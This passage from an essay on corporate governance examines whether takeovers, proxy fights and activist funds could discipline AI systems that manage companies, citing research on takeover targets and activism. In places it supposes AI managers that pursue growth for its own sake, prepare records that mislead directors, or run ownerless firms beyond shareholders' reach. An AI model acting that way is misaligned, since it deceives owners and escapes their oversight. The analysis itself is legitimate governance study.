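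Founders with this much power can be patient. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, points out that Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders used similar voting power to fund decade-long bets that paid off, but that such power has often entrenched failure. Davis argues that pay in shares, a watchful board and other pressures on a chief executive are not enough unless somebody can replace one who does the job badly.

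A founder in Musk's position could dismiss an AI manager at once or keep a bad one indefinitely. Musk's Class B shares can pass to family members and certain trusts without losing their extra votes. A trustee who voted as an AI system advised could then control a company that no hostile bidder could take over. Such a company could still buy others. SpaceX acquired Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026.

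### Human directors and companies without owners

Delaware requires directors to be natural persons (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026). An AI system therefore can't sit on the board, but it can still end up running the company.

The easiest way for an AI system to run a company is for human directors to approve whatever it proposes. Companies have also given AI systems titles. *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (Romanova, 2025) lists an AI "chief executive" at the Chinese company NetDragon and a non-voting AI observer on the board of International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi. A title is weak evidence that a system decides anything, and a non-voting observer may influence the directors more than a chief executive in name only.

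ECGI's *Self-Driving Corporations?*, an essay on AI and company law, predicts that machines will first replace human boards in subsidiaries with very limited functions. The parent company would still own such a subsidiary and could presumably shut it down.

In 2014, the legal scholar Shawn Bayern proposed a more radical route using a limited liability company, which doesn't need a board of directors. Its only owner would sign an agreement that leaves all decisions to software, and then withdraw. The company would keep operating under the agreement with no owner. Scholars dispute whether courts would accept this.

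Arbel and colleagues want new legislation that would let AI systems run companies openly while identifiable humans own them. The human owner of such an "A-corp" would give an AI manager a digital certificate, and the company would need that certificate to make a contract or spend money. The company would have no human board, but its owner could still sell it.

An ordinary takeover is impossible if a business has no traceable owner. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* describes a hypothetical automated newsletter business whose ownership records disappear while its software keeps producing the newsletter and collecting payments. A bidder would have nobody to buy the shares from, and a challenger would have no shareholders to persuade. The business might also escape tax, which would let it undercut competitors whose owners pay it.

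The article proposes giving such a business a new owner. If the software is on a server that only one person uses, that person would own the business. If it is in the cloud, the first party to gain access and take custody would own the business, and the government or a charity could offer a bounty if it wasn't worth the trouble. That party, quite possibly an AI-run company, would take over without paying a premium or having to show that it was a good manager.

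In *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* (1986), the legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that comes to own itself by buying back all its shares, and then replaces its people with computers. Under Delaware law a company can't vote its own shares, so no one could elect a new board. The existing directors could stay in office and fill vacancies themselves.

When a company buys back its own shares, the last one is the hardest to buy, because whoever holds it has a claim on the whole company. Suppose a $7 billion company has bought back all but two of its shares. A fair price for the first is $3.5 billion, and a fair price for the second is the remaining $3.5 billion, so buying both would leave the company with nothing. A company could own itself and stay in business only if its last shareholders sold their shares below a fair price or gave them away. A founder who cared more about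 the company than about any heirs might do that. Lenders could still take such a company to court if it failed to repay them, but if it had no debts, no investor could remove its management.

### Replacing an AI manager without a takeover

The board of an ordinary company can dismiss an AI manager that performs badly. This avoids Coffee's problem with takeover premiums, which in the earlier example kept bidders away from a company worth $100 a share if well run until its price fell below $80. If directors can switch to a better AI system for $2 a share, switching is worthwhile whenever the price would otherwise stay below $98. Shareholders also keep the whole gain. In the example of the company trading at $70, they would gain $28 a share after the cost of switching, compared with $15 if they accepted the bidder's $85.

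Directors could also test a replacement more thoroughly than they can test a human candidate. They could give it the information the current manager had before last year's largest decisions and compare its answers with the manager's, or let it run one division for six months.

But $2 a share could be far too low. In Patel's fully automated company, dismissing the AI chief executive would also mean replacing much of the workforce. And if only a few developers sell systems that can run a large company, the replacement may have the same faults.

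Directors first have to notice that something is wrong, and they may rely on AI for that too. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that directors already use AI tools to get through their board papers and to come up with challenging questions for meetings. This probably helps a director who would otherwise skim the papers, but it helps much less if the model suggesting the questions also wrote the papers.

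Courts may find it hard to tell a careful board from one that only looks careful. In the Airgas case, a majority of independent directors who had relied on legal and financial advisers was enough for an initial showing of good faith and reasonable investigation, and Chandler stressed that the board had used three financial advisers. Suppose each adviser misses one bad proposal in five. All three would miss fewer than one in 100 if their mistakes were independent, but could miss as many as one in five if they relied on the same AI model.

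Judges can look more closely when shareholders sue. In the Williams case, directors had not seen a draft of the pill before or during the first board meeting. The evidence showed that the company's top lawyer recommended a second meeting partly to show that they had given the pill proper consideration. Records of what directors asked an AI system, and whether they rejected its answers, could be just as revealing. But *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* notes that courts rarely enforce the duty to act in the company's best interests.

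Lawmakers could also regulate the AI manager directly. ECGI suggests an official assessment of the controlling algorithm before a company uses it, or strict liability for unlawful harm, with compulsory insurance. An insurer with money at risk might examine an AI manager more carefully than a board would. But these measures are meant to protect outsiders, so a system that wastes shareholders' money on lawful expansion could still satisfy them.

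Skeptics reply that a board unable to judge its AI manager is no better a check than a bid. It may be worse, since a bidder that misjudges a company loses money, while a director who accepts a misleading report may face no consequences for years. Directors do have better access than bidders, because they can demand internal records and order tests. The Airgas case shows that this can matter, since even the bidder's own nominees sided with the rest of the board once they had joined it. But those nominees were studying plans that people had written. If the AI manager prepares all the records, a director may know little more than a bidder or a shareholder does.

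A board can narrow the gap by ordering a fixed payout, which directors can check as easily as shareholders can. It could also pay for an audit by people who use a different AI model and collect their own data. Either step requires directors willing to slow the company down, which competition may discourage.

Under Delaware law, a board that fails to oversee its managers can also block a takeover. The same directors who don't see that their AI manager is wasting money decide whether to keep the poison pill, and they may ask the AI manager for advice on that too. If they keep it, shareholders would have to replace them before the bid could go ahead, whereas in Britain the bidder could still take its offer to the shareholders.

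## The case for proxy fights and activist funds over bids

A bidder has to buy a company before it can replace the people in charge, while an activist fund buys a few percent of the shares and tries to win over the other shareholders, or to worry the board enough that it gives in without a vote. Supporters prefer this to a takeover because the shareholders keep the company and most of the gain from any improvement.

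### How a campaign works

The fund starts by looking for a company that could be worth much more than its share price. *Shareholder Activism Approaching the 2026 Midpoint* (Alsheimer, Ho and Shim, 2026) describes the usual candidates from the point of view of lawyers who defend companies. Some own largely unrelated businesses that would be worth more apart. Others spend heavily without a clear link to the value they say they are building, which is a fair description of growth-seeking management. Unhappy shareholders are another sign. About 12 percent of companies that lost a shareholder vote on executive pay in 2025 had attracted an activist by mid-2026, compared with a normal rate of about 5 percent (Saffari, 2026, *2026 Proxy Season Review*).

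The fund then buys shares quietly. It wants to do most of its buying before it discloses its stake, because the price often jumps then. Some funds never reach the 5 percent threshold for disclosure, as with Ancora's stake in Warner.

Talks between the fund and the board usually begin in private. If they stall, the fund can publish its demands and nominate its own candidates for the board. Nominations are due some months before the annual meeting, where shareholders vote on the candidates unless the board settles first. In a typical settlement, the company gives the fund a seat or two, and the fund agrees to support the board's other candidates and stop campaigning for a while.

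Since 2022, American companies have had to use a **universal proxy card** in contested board elections. Before that, each side sent out a card listing only its own candidates, and a shareholder who voted by mail had to pick one card. Now both cards list all the candidates, so she can vote for candidates from both sides.

Suppose a fund nominates six people for a board of ten. Holders of 40 percent of the votes want all six, 35 percent want none, and 25 percent want one new director to monitor the others. Under the old rules, the last group decided the outcome, because all six won if it used the fund's card and lost if it used the board's. With a universal card, that group can vote for the one challenger it likes, who gets 65 percent while the other five get 40. Saffari concludes that the card has made a single seat easier to win and a majority nearly impossible. A fund can therefore place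 one director on an AI manager's board more easily than it can replace the board.

### The economics of a 6 percent stake

A shareholder with one ten-thousandth of a company has too little at stake to fight its managers, even when they are about to waste $100 million. A fund with 6 percent would save $6 million by stopping them. The fund pays for the whole campaign and other shareholders get 94 percent of the benefit, but at a large company a 6 percent stake is enough to justify the cost.

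Suppose a company has 100 million shares that trade at $70 each and would be worth $100 each under good management. An activist fund buys 6 million shares for $420 million and spends $10 million on its campaign.

| | Takeover at $85 a share | Campaign with a 6 percent stake |
|---|---|---|
| Money needed, including costs | $8.75 billion | $430 million |
| Gain to the bidder or fund, after costs | $1.25 billion | $170 million |
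| Gain to the other shareholders | $1.5 billion | $2.82 billion |
| Cost of the bid or campaign | $250 million | $10 million |

The table overstates the campaign's benefit by assuming that the fund achieves everything a new owner would. A fund with two directors out of ten often can't. If it achieves less than half of the $30 improvement, the other shareholders would have done better to sell for $85. They also pay for the board's defence, a cost the table leaves out.

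Even so, a campaign can pay when a bid would not. Let s be the fund's stake, G the gain in the company's value if the campaign succeeds, p the chance of success and C the cost. The campaign is worth starting if:

p × s × G > C

If the fund has an even chance of success, a 6 percent stake and costs of $10 million, G has to be more than $333 million, or $3.33 a share, for it to make money. In the earlier example, bidders lost interest once the shares reached $80, but the fund could still make money at $96. Nobody can estimate a company's potential that precisely, but managers could waste much less money before someone had a reason to intervene.

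The fund also avoids Grossman and Hart's free-rider problem because it doesn't need anyone to sell. A shareholder who votes for change keeps her shares and her part of the gain. A poison pill is not much of an obstacle either, as long as the fund stays below the ownership level that triggers it.

The fund still needs a majority of the votes cast. If holders of 80 million shares vote, the fund, which owns 6 million, must win just over 34 million of the other 74 million, or 46 percent. A few large institutions often hold enough of those shares to decide the result. If the company's founder has a majority of the votes, the fund can only make suggestions.

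### Why owners might prefer it

If every bidder were run by AI, shareholders who trusted none of them could still elect different directors. A proxy fight would let shareholders keep the company and put someone on the board to find out what its AI manager was doing, whereas a takeover bid would make them choose between that manager and the buyer's.

Shareholders can also use votes to express more than a price, which offers some protection against amoral drift, but recent votes give this argument little support. Saffari counts 146 shareholder proposals on environmental and social questions that went to a vote in 2026. None passed, and average support was around 10 percent. Individual shareholders and campaign groups made these proposals, not activist funds, and fund managers cast many of the votes on behalf of savers who may have felt differently. Still, the results don't suggest that most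 shareholders want to put other goals ahead of money.

The best argument is that activists' demands can limit a growth-seeking AI manager without replacing it. Lazard's *Review of Shareholder Activism* (2026) finds demands about the use of capital in 39 percent of campaigns worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 23 percent historically, with much of the increase in Japan. Such demands are often for higher dividends or share buybacks. If an activist won a lasting payout rule, like the one that capped growth in the Marris example, it would limit how much the manager could expand the company. A break-up would also limit the manager by making the company smaller.

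A sale of the whole company is different because it needs a buyer. Activists demanded mergers, sales or spin-offs in 39 percent of campaigns in the first half of 2026, according to *Shareholder Activism* (Ervine, 2026), a summary of figures from the bank Barclays. More than half of those demands called for the company to explore a sale (Barclays, 2026), which is about a fifth of all campaigns.

These demands rise and fall with the takeover market. *Shareholder Activism* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that deals featured in a record 61 percent of new campaigns in the last quarter of 2025 and 29 percent in the first quarter of 2026, apparently because conditions for deals had been disappointing. These demands then rose by 63 percent in the second quarter. A fund that wants a sale depends on the same bidders as Manne's argument did. If the only buyers are growth-seekers,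 the fund may get shareholders a good price but hand the company to managers they would have voted against.

### Do the targets do better?

Brav, Jiang and colleagues studied hand-collected data on American campaigns from 2001 to 2006 in *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (2008). The target's shares rose about 7 percent relative to the market around the announcement and did not fall back over the following year. Funds got all or part of what they asked for in two-thirds of cases, usually without much conflict. Afterwards, the companies paid out more to shareholders, their operating performance improved, and more of their chief executives left.

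For the $7 billion company in the example, a 7 percent rise is worth $490 million. The fund, which owns 6 percent, gains about $29 million, nearly three times what it spent on the campaign. The other shareholders gain $4.90 a share, much less than the $15 they would get from a takeover at $85. But the 7 percent is an average across all campaigns, including failures, and activists target far more companies than hostile bidders do. In a review of the research, Brav, Jiang and Kim estimate that activist funds target 200 to 300 American public companies a year.

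Martin Lipton, the inventor of the poison pill, has long argued that activists achieve such gains by harming the company in the long term. Lucian Bebchuk summarized the charge in The Wall Street Journal (2013): activists push up the share price and leave, and "don't stick around to eat their own cooking". In *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang (2015) tested this claim on about 2,000 campaigns that began between 1994 and 2007, following the companies for five years. They found no sign that the early gains later reversed, even after hostile campaigns or ones that made companies invest less. Nor did they find that shares did unusually badly after the activist sold.

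This is a good answer to the claim that activists push up the share price and then sell, but it is weaker evidence that they improve companies. Activists choose companies that are doing badly, and some of those would have recovered anyway. If the targets' value rises by 5 percent over three years while similar companies that no activist touched rise by 7 percent, the campaigns will look successful even though they may have done harm. Cremers and three co-authors made this kind of comparison in 2015 and concluded that activism more likely destroys long-term value. Wachtell Lipton's *Hedge Fund Activism And Long-Term Firm Value* calls their study "very impressive". The law firm makes its money defending boards, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but finding a fair comparison is a real problem.

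The size of the targets is another difficulty. deHaan, Larcker and McClure (2018), in *Long-Term Economic Consequences of Hedge Fund Activist Interventions*, found that the smallest fifth of targets, worth $22 million on average, accounted for the long-term gains in earlier studies, which gave every company equal weight. If one $22 million company gains 30 percent and four $2 billion companies each lose 1 percent, the average return is 5.2 percent, but shareholders as a group lose about $73 million. When deHaan and colleagues weighted companies by value, they found no long-term effect distinguishable from zero. They also found no improvement in operating performance when they compared targets with companies that had been doing equally badly.

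Robin Greenwood and Michael Schor argued in 2009 that activists make money mainly by getting their targets sold. In their sample, a target's shares did well when somebody later bought the company, but did not do detectably better than the market when it stayed independent. If that holds generally, activism is more a way of arranging takeovers than an alternative to them, which weakens the case for preferring it when every bidder is run by AI. The gains would come from bidders, so if AI-run bidders overpay, activists should profit too, but long-term owners would benefit only if they took cash.

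The announcement gains are well established, and there is little evidence that they later disappear. It is much less certain that activists improve how large companies are run, and those are the companies most likely to matter if AI managers pursue growth.

### Many campaigns, few votes

Counts of activist campaigns in 2026 vary with the definition. For the first half of the year, Bloomberg's *H1 2026 Global Activism Review* (2026) counted 390 worldwide, one fewer than a year earlier. Lazard counted 184, a record, and Barclays counted 136, up from 130. *2025 Review of Shareholder Activism* (Rossman, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) called 2025 the busiest year so far, with 255 campaigns. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026) describes a sharp fall in campaigns during the season, but most of the other counts show activism holding steady or growing.

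Sources agree more on how campaigns end. Saffari tracked 98 campaigns to a conclusion in 2026, and six went to a vote. Activists won 58 board seats, 57 of them through settlements. Governance Intelligence's *US activists overwhelmingly opted for settlements in 2026 proxy season, research shows* (2026) cites a separate count by Diligent, in which 84 of 85 US seats came from settlements. Only 12 proxy contests advanced in the United States in the first half of 2026, a third fewer than a year earlier. Companies and funds took an average of 36 days to settle, more than twice as long as in early 2025.

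Board seats have also become harder to get. Alsheimer and colleagues report that 17 percent of campaigns between January and early June gained one, down from 27 percent a year before. When boards let shareholders decide, management usually wins, as it did in 76 percent of the contests counted by Kingsdale Advisors (2026), a Toronto firm. Still, Saffari counts 49 chief executives who left within a year of an activist's arrival. Some would have left anyway, but activism puts managers' jobs at risk without anyone having to buy the company.

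Settlements between activist funds and boards weaken the claim that activism lets owners express what they want. The two sides negotiate in private, usually under the threat of a vote that never takes place, and the other shareholders learn the terms afterwards. Those shareholders benefit if the fund shares their aims, but if it doesn't, they have no say until the next election.

### Lionsgate and the "AI era"

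The campaign at the film studio Lionsgate shows what a fund may ask for when investors are nervous about AI. It began in December 2024, when Anson Funds, one of the studio's five largest independent shareholders, was holding private talks with its managers and board. Anson thought the shares were too cheap and wanted the company to consider selling itself after separating from Starz, its cable and streaming business. It also suggested selling the unscripted television division. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Activist Anson Takes Lionsgate Studios Stake, May Push for Sale* (2024), Anson's head of activism, Sagar Gupta, already thought the studio would appeal to AI companies as well as media groups.

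In July 2026 Gupta wrote to Lionsgate's board again, urging the studio to redefine itself for AI or put itself up for sale. *Lionsgate faces activist pressure to sell itself in ‘AI era’* (Goswami, 2026) made the letter public in August. Gupta argued that investors were sorting companies into AI winners and losers, and that Lionsgate's shares had dropped when new video models such as Sora and Seedance came out. In Gupta's view, investors assumed that a studio was "more likely to be an AI casualty than an AI beneficiary".

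Anson believed they were wrong. Dina (2026), in *Lionsgate pushed to sell as market prices it as an AI loser*, explains that Anson thought AI companies would pay to license Lionsgate's library of about 20,000 titles, and blamed the studio for not telling investors this. Disney had already licensed more than 200 characters to OpenAI's Sora alongside a $1 billion investment. Anson also pointed out in the letter that Amazon had bought the studio MGM and Microsoft had bought the games company Activision Blizzard.

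Anson had wanted a sale for a year and a half before it wrote this letter, so AI may have been a new argument for an old demand. The share price suggests that other investors were thinking about a sale too. TheWrap's *Will Lionsgate Be Sold?* reports that the shares began 2026 above $9, passed $16 in the summer as takeover talk grew, and later fell back to $11.72. In *Anson campaign leads to governance settlement and board appointment at Lionsgate Studios*, Anson's law firm, Goodmans, credits the fund with setting off a second wave of activism, which ended in a settlement that put the former Treasury secretary Steven Mnuchin on the board and allowed him to build a stake of up to 17.5 percent.

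Anson did not ask Lionsgate to let an AI system run the studio, and licensing old films is a long way from that. But other activists are also pressing companies about AI. Lazard found that 46 percent of campaigns at technology companies in early 2026 included demands about strategy, many of them about the company's approach to AI. Boards face other pressures to use AI too. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* notes that directors don't want their companies to fall behind competitors, and that cutting costs with AI counts as serving shareholders under the usual understanding of a board's job.

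In Critch's account of the production web, boards stop checking their AI managers' decisions because of competition from faster rivals. An activist fund could apply the same pressure sooner. If a company's directors reviewed every large decision and its rivals' directors didn't, a fund could estimate how much the delay cost shareholders and ask them to elect a less cautious board. Funds will restrain growth-seeking managers, as supporters of activism tend to assume, when restraint raises the share price. They may demand the opposite when investors will pay more for shares in faster companies.

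### If the activist were AI-run

Nobody has reported an activist fund that lets an AI system choose its targets, decide its demands and negotiate with boards. If one existed, its behavior would depend a good deal on whose money it managed. Activist funds generally invest for pension funds, endowments and rich individuals. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Hedge Fund Activism And Long-Term Firm Value* notes that they lock up investors' money for longer than other hedge funds do. This gives them time to finish a campaign, but they must eventually return the money. An AI-run fund on these terms would have human investors who could leave if it wasted their savings.

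An AI-run company that bought stakes with its own profits would not answer to anyone in that way. It could buy 6 percent of a competitor and press for the closure of a factory that competed with its own. It would lose a little on its stake but gain a lot from the reduced competition. The company would have a strong incentive to present the closure as good discipline, though other shareholders might see through this.

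Fees also affect an activist fund's incentives. Hedge funds have traditionally charged about 2 percent of assets a year and 20 percent of profits. On the $420 million stake in the example, that is $8.4 million a year whatever happens, and about $34 million if the campaign succeeds completely. The share of profits rewards the fund for raising the share price, but the annual fee rewards it for growing, since a $10 billion fund collects $200 million a year even if none of its campaigns works. An AI system has no use for the fees, but the firm that owns it does, and would probably choose a system that was good at earning them. Shareholders who hoped an activist would stop their company from pursuing growth for its own sake might find that the activist fund was pursuing it too.

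Paying the firm a share of profits also encourages it to gamble, because it doesn't share the losses. If the firm takes 20% of profits and a campaign is equally likely to gain or lose $100 million, on average the firm earns $10 million in performance fees and its investors lose $10 million. A human manager might hold back to protect their reputation or their own savings in the fund. The usual remedy is to require managers to invest their own money in the fund, but that wouldn't deter an AI system that doesn't care about money.

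The largest change might come from cheaper campaigns. At a company worth $200 million, a 6 percent stake costs $12 million. If a campaign costs $2 million and has an even chance of success, a successful one must raise the company's value by a third for the fund to break even. If AI systems did the research, wrote the letters and handled most of the legal work for $100,000, a 1.7 percent increase would be enough. Thousands of small companies that activists now ignore would become possible targets. These are also closer in size to the companies where deHaan and colleagues found the gains, although a $22 million company would still need a 15 percent increase.

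Cheap campaigns would also make large stakes unnecessary. In the $7 billion company, a fund with only 0.1 percent, or $7 million of shares, could profit from a $100,000 campaign that raised the company's value by 3 percent. But it would also risk little by backing a bad idea. If its demands cut the company's value by 10 percent, the fund would lose $700,000 on its shares and the other shareholders would lose $699 million. A fund with 6 percent would lose $42 million, so it would have more reason to check its analysis. Today the cost of a campaign deters most people who aren't fairly sure of their case.

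Boards might respond to activist campaigns by settling. If answering each campaign costs a company $2 million and starting one costs $100,000, directors have a reason to make small concessions even to funds that could never win a vote, and AI-run funds would soon learn which boards make them. Boards could use AI to reduce the cost of answering campaigns, and a board that always refused weak demands would attract fewer of them. How safely it could refuse would depend on how well other shareholders could tell weak demands from strong ones.

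Fund managers may also use AI to decide how to vote. Large investors used to rely heavily on ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise them on voting. Alsheimer and colleagues report that several big asset managers now rely less on these firms and more on their own voting tools, some of which use AI. Saffari already recommends that companies consider how AI systems will interpret what they publish. An AI-run fund could test its arguments on thousands of simulated voters before sending a letter, and an AI manager could do the same with its reply. Fund managers would then have to choose between arguments that both sides had tested on software very similar to their own.

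## Whether takeovers have punished growth-seeking managers

People have run every bidder so far, and economists have studied what those bidders bought and how the purchases turned out. The findings partly support Manne's view that takeovers discipline managers, which predicts that bidders go after companies that waste money and that the new owners waste less. They also partly support the view that takeovers mostly replace one growth-seeking management with another, which predicts that managers can protect themselves by growing and that buyers often pay too much.

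### Which companies attract bids

In the 1970s the economist Ajit Singh compared British companies that were taken over with companies that survived. Very unprofitable companies were somewhat more likely to be taken over, but a large company with poor profits was safer than a small one with good profits. The manager of a large company who feared a bid could reduce the risk more by growing than by raising profits.

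Burkart and Panunzi report that studies of Britain and the United States consistently find that targets are smaller than other companies, but only some find that hostile bidders choose companies that are doing badly. Size may protect managers only because few buyers can afford a very large company, but a manager who seeks growth still gets that protection.

In *Are Hostile Takeovers Different?*, Browne and Rosengren looked for signs of bad management in 20 American companies that received contested tender offers in 1985. The table's figures for targets are averages for the middle half of each group, which excludes extreme cases.

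| In 1984 | Hostile targets | Other targets | All industrial companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on shareholders' equity | 11.8% | 12.4% | 13.3% |
| Share price relative to book value | 1.11 | 1.29 | 1.44 |
| Share of profit paid out as dividends | 35% | 20% | 38% |
| Capital spending relative to depreciation | 1.64 | 1.56 | 1.76 |

Hostile targets were bigger than other targets, and this was the only statistically significant difference. They were also a little cheaper and a little less profitable. They don't look like companies run by growth-seeking managers, who would pay out little and invest a lot. They weren't failing either, since only two of the 20 had lost money in 1983, and in 1984 almost as many earned clearly more than their industry's average as earned clearly less. Browne and Rosengren doubted that hostile bids taught managers much, because managers couldn't tell from the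 targets what to avoid.

Bhide's *The Causes and Consequences of Hostile Takeovers* reached nearly the opposite view of the same years. It examined the contested tender offers of 1985 and 1986 using financial accounts, company filings, analysts' reports and news stories, and judged that the great majority of targets had poor records. Friendly buyers were more likely to choose well-managed companies with good growth prospects.

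The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Bhide found that hostile buyers typically expected to profit by breaking up diversified companies and selling the parts. A company that has bought businesses it shouldn't own can still earn a respectable return on average, as the growth-seeker in the Marris example did, so one or two years of financial ratios may not reveal the problem. Browne and Rosengren also had only 20 hostile targets, so they could have missed a fairly large difference.

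Bhide's findings support a narrower kind of discipline than Manne described. The buyers expected to sell the pieces to others for more, not to run the businesses better themselves. In *Hostile Takeovers in the 1980s*, Bhagat, Shleifer and Vishny (1990) examined all 62 American hostile contests of at least $50 million between 1984 and 1986, 50 of which ended in a purchase. They called the wave a return to corporate specialization.

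Bidders who seek profit and bidders who seek growth both prefer a low price, so studying targets can't show what buyers want. So after studying the acquired companies, Kuehn also studied the raiders.

### Does a low share price attract a bid?

Manne's theory depends on low share prices attracting bidders, but most early studies found little or no connection between share prices and bids. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2011), in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, explained why a real connection could be hard to see. Investors who expect a bid push the price up beforehand, as in the earlier example of the $70 company that traded at $77.50. A researcher who compares prices then finds that the target wasn't especially cheap, although its cheapness attracted the bidder.

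Edmans and colleagues studied 6,555 bids for American companies between 1980 and 2007. They estimated each company's discount, which is how far its value fell below that of a successful company in the same industry. In an ordinary statistical comparison, a company at the 75th percentile of discount was only one percentage point more likely to receive a bid the following year than a company at the 25th.

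To separate the effect of share prices on bids from the effect of expected bids on share prices, Edmans and colleagues used withdrawals from mutual funds as an instrument, meaning something that changes the share price but has no other effect on the chance of a bid. When savers pull a lot of money out of a fund, it has to sell shares, which can lower the prices of companies that have done nothing wrong. Fund managers might choose which shares to sell because of what they know about a company, so Edmans and colleagues ignored the actual sales and assumed that each fund sold a little of everything it owned. They also left out funds that specialize in one industry, since a takeover wave there might affect savers' decisions.

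With the instrument, the same difference in discount raised the chance of a bid by seven percentage points, more than doubling the average of about 6 percent a year. This is the best-known evidence that a falling share price exposes managers to takeover. But the method is designed to isolate price falls that were not the managers' fault, so the extra bids were not a punishment for waste. They are evidence that takeovers discipline managers only if bidders respond the same way to price falls caused by waste, which is plausible, though a low price would also attract bidders who were themselves seeking growth.

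The seven-point estimate now looks unreliable. Wardlaw (2020), in *Measuring Mutual Fund Flow Pressure as Shock to Stock Returns*, found a mistake in the standard way of calculating pressure from withdrawals. Researchers divide the value of the shares that funds would have to sell, at last quarter's price, by the value of all trading in the shares, at this quarter's price. If funds would have to sell 1 million of the 10 million shares traded, and the price stays at $100, the pressure is 10 percent. If the price falls to $50 for any reason, the same sales come to 20 percent. The measure therefore rises when a company's shares do badly, perhaps because its managers are bad, which an instrument has to exclude. After Wardlaw corrected the mistake, withdrawals had almost no measured effect on share prices, and many published results disappeared.

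Berger (2018), in *Does Stock Mispricing Drive Firm Policies?*, found another problem with the same measure. Companies cut investment by 0.25 percent after large withdrawals supposedly depressed their shares. But the same companies cut it by 0.5 percent after withdrawals too small to force any sales, so they must have differed from other companies in another way. Berger tested investment, share issues and payouts rather than takeovers, but a hidden difference of this kind could also affect which companies receive bids. That leaves the one-point connection and a good argument that the true figure is higher.

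The size of takeover premiums doesn't prove that the old managers were wasting money either. In *Cash is King*, Malmendier, Opp and Saidi (2011) studied bids that failed between 1980 and 2008. Targets of failed cash bids stayed about 15 percent more valuable than before the bid, while targets of failed bids in shares fell back to their old price. The researchers conclude that a cash bid alerts investors to a company they had undervalued. For the $70 company, a 15 percent rise is $10.50, or more than two-thirds of the $15 premium. Some of that rise could still come from discipline, if managers who have survived one bid work harder to avoid another.

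### Bad buyers as targets

The evidence that takeovers punish expansion is better for expansion by acquisition. Mitchell and Lehn (1990), in *Do Bad Bidders Become Good Targets?*, compared acquisitions by companies that later became takeover targets with acquisitions by companies that didn't. According to Mitchell's *The Value of Corporate Takeovers*, the sample covered 1,158 American companies, 280 of which made 401 large acquisitions between 1982 and 1986. Each acquisition cost at least 5 percent of the buyer's market value.

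| What happened to the buyer | Acquisitions | Buyer's shares relative to the market | Acquisitions later sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became a hostile target | 70 | –3.2% | 40% |
| Became a friendly target | 43 | –3.9% | 42% |
| Did not become a target | 232 | +3.5% | 9% |

(The share-price figures run from 20 trading days before the announcement to 40 days after it. The table leaves out 56 acquisitions by companies that went bankrupt, restructured or had some other unusual experience.)

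Investors disliked these purchases before anyone bid for the buyer, and were good at spotting the worst ones. A future target's shares fell by about 9 percent relative to the market when it made an acquisition that it or its new owner later sold, but barely changed when the acquisition was kept.

The tire maker Goodyear was one such buyer. In 1983 it paid about $800 million for an oil company, Celeron, and its shares fell 10 percent on the day of the announcement. Three years later the financier James Goldsmith made a hostile bid, promising to sell the oil business and concentrate on tires. Goodyear fought him off by selling most of its petroleum assets itself and borrowing to buy back about half its shares. The borrowing raised its long-term debt from $1 billion in 1985 to $3.3 billion in 1987. The chief executive left afterwards, but Mitchell attributes this to Goodyear's retirement age.

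The gap in later sales overstates how bad the targets' acquisitions were, because it includes businesses sold by targets to fend off a bid or by their new owners afterward, while a company that never faced a bid could keep a poor acquisition indefinitely. Share prices are better evidence because they moved before these sales. Targets of friendly bids had done as badly as targets of hostile ones, which makes sense if, as a study cited by Burkart and Panunzi suggests, bids become hostile mostly because of how the buyer chooses to negotiate.

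Michael Jensen had offered an explanation for this pattern in 1986. He defined free cash flow as the cash a company has left after paying for every project that would earn at least what investors require. Suppose a company generates $1 billion a year and has $400 million of such projects. Shareholders would like the other $600 million, but managers who hand it over end up running a smaller company, so they are tempted to spend it on projects that earn too little. Jensen's theory predicts that cash-rich companies will make bad acquisitions and attract bidders, who can profit just by stopping the spending. It also explains why debt helps, since managers, like those at Goodyear, cannot spend money they owe to banks.

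Buyers with more debt seem to make better acquisitions, judging by how their shares respond. Mitchell warns that this could be because lenders restrain indebted buyers, or because good managers find it easier to borrow. Jensen's theory fits the oil industry of the early 1980s particularly well. But outside large oil and gas companies, Burkart and Panunzi find no systematic evidence that targets had overinvested in their own projects, or that capital spending changed after a takeover.

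Research on leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a company largely with borrowed money, supports the same conclusion. Edmans and colleagues cite one study in which the companies' sales changed at about the same rate as those of other companies, and another that found no significant difference in research spending. The companies improved by cutting expenses and using working capital better. Takeovers in the 1980s seem to have punished managers for buying the wrong companies and letting expenses run too high. There is much less evidence that they punished managers for building too many factories, which a growth-seeking AI manager could do without acquiring another company.

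### How the buyers have done

If growth-seekers often win the bidding, as Mueller expected, the buyers' shareholders should lose money. In *Do Managerial Objectives Drive Bad Acquisitions?*, Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1990) studied how buyers' share prices responded to 326 American acquisitions between 1975 and 1987. Returns were lower, and mostly negative, when the buyer diversified, when it bought a fast-growing company, or when its managers had previously performed poorly. We would expect managers who want a larger company to diversify and buy growth, though an honest manager could also overpay for a fashionable company.

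In *A Reexamination of the Conglomerate Merger Wave in the 1960s*, Hubbard and Palia studied 392 buyers and found that diversifying acquisitions tended to raise the buyer's share price. The gains were largest when a company with plenty of money bought one that had trouble raising it, and buyers generally kept the target's managers. Conglomerates may have been useful when companies found it harder to raise money from investors, or investors may have been wrong about them. Either way, raiders in the 1980s made money by undoing a kind of expansion that investors had rewarded twenty years earlier. Takeovers can punish managers for pursuing growth only when investors dislike that growth enough for the share price to fall.

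Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz calculated in 2005 that the shareholders of American buyers lost $240 billion around the announcement of acquisitions between 1998 and 2001, or 12 cents for every dollar spent. A few enormous deals, made by companies whose shares were very highly valued at the time, accounted for the loss. Without those deals, buyers' shareholders would have gained overall. This is evidence against the idea that a high share price identifies good managers.

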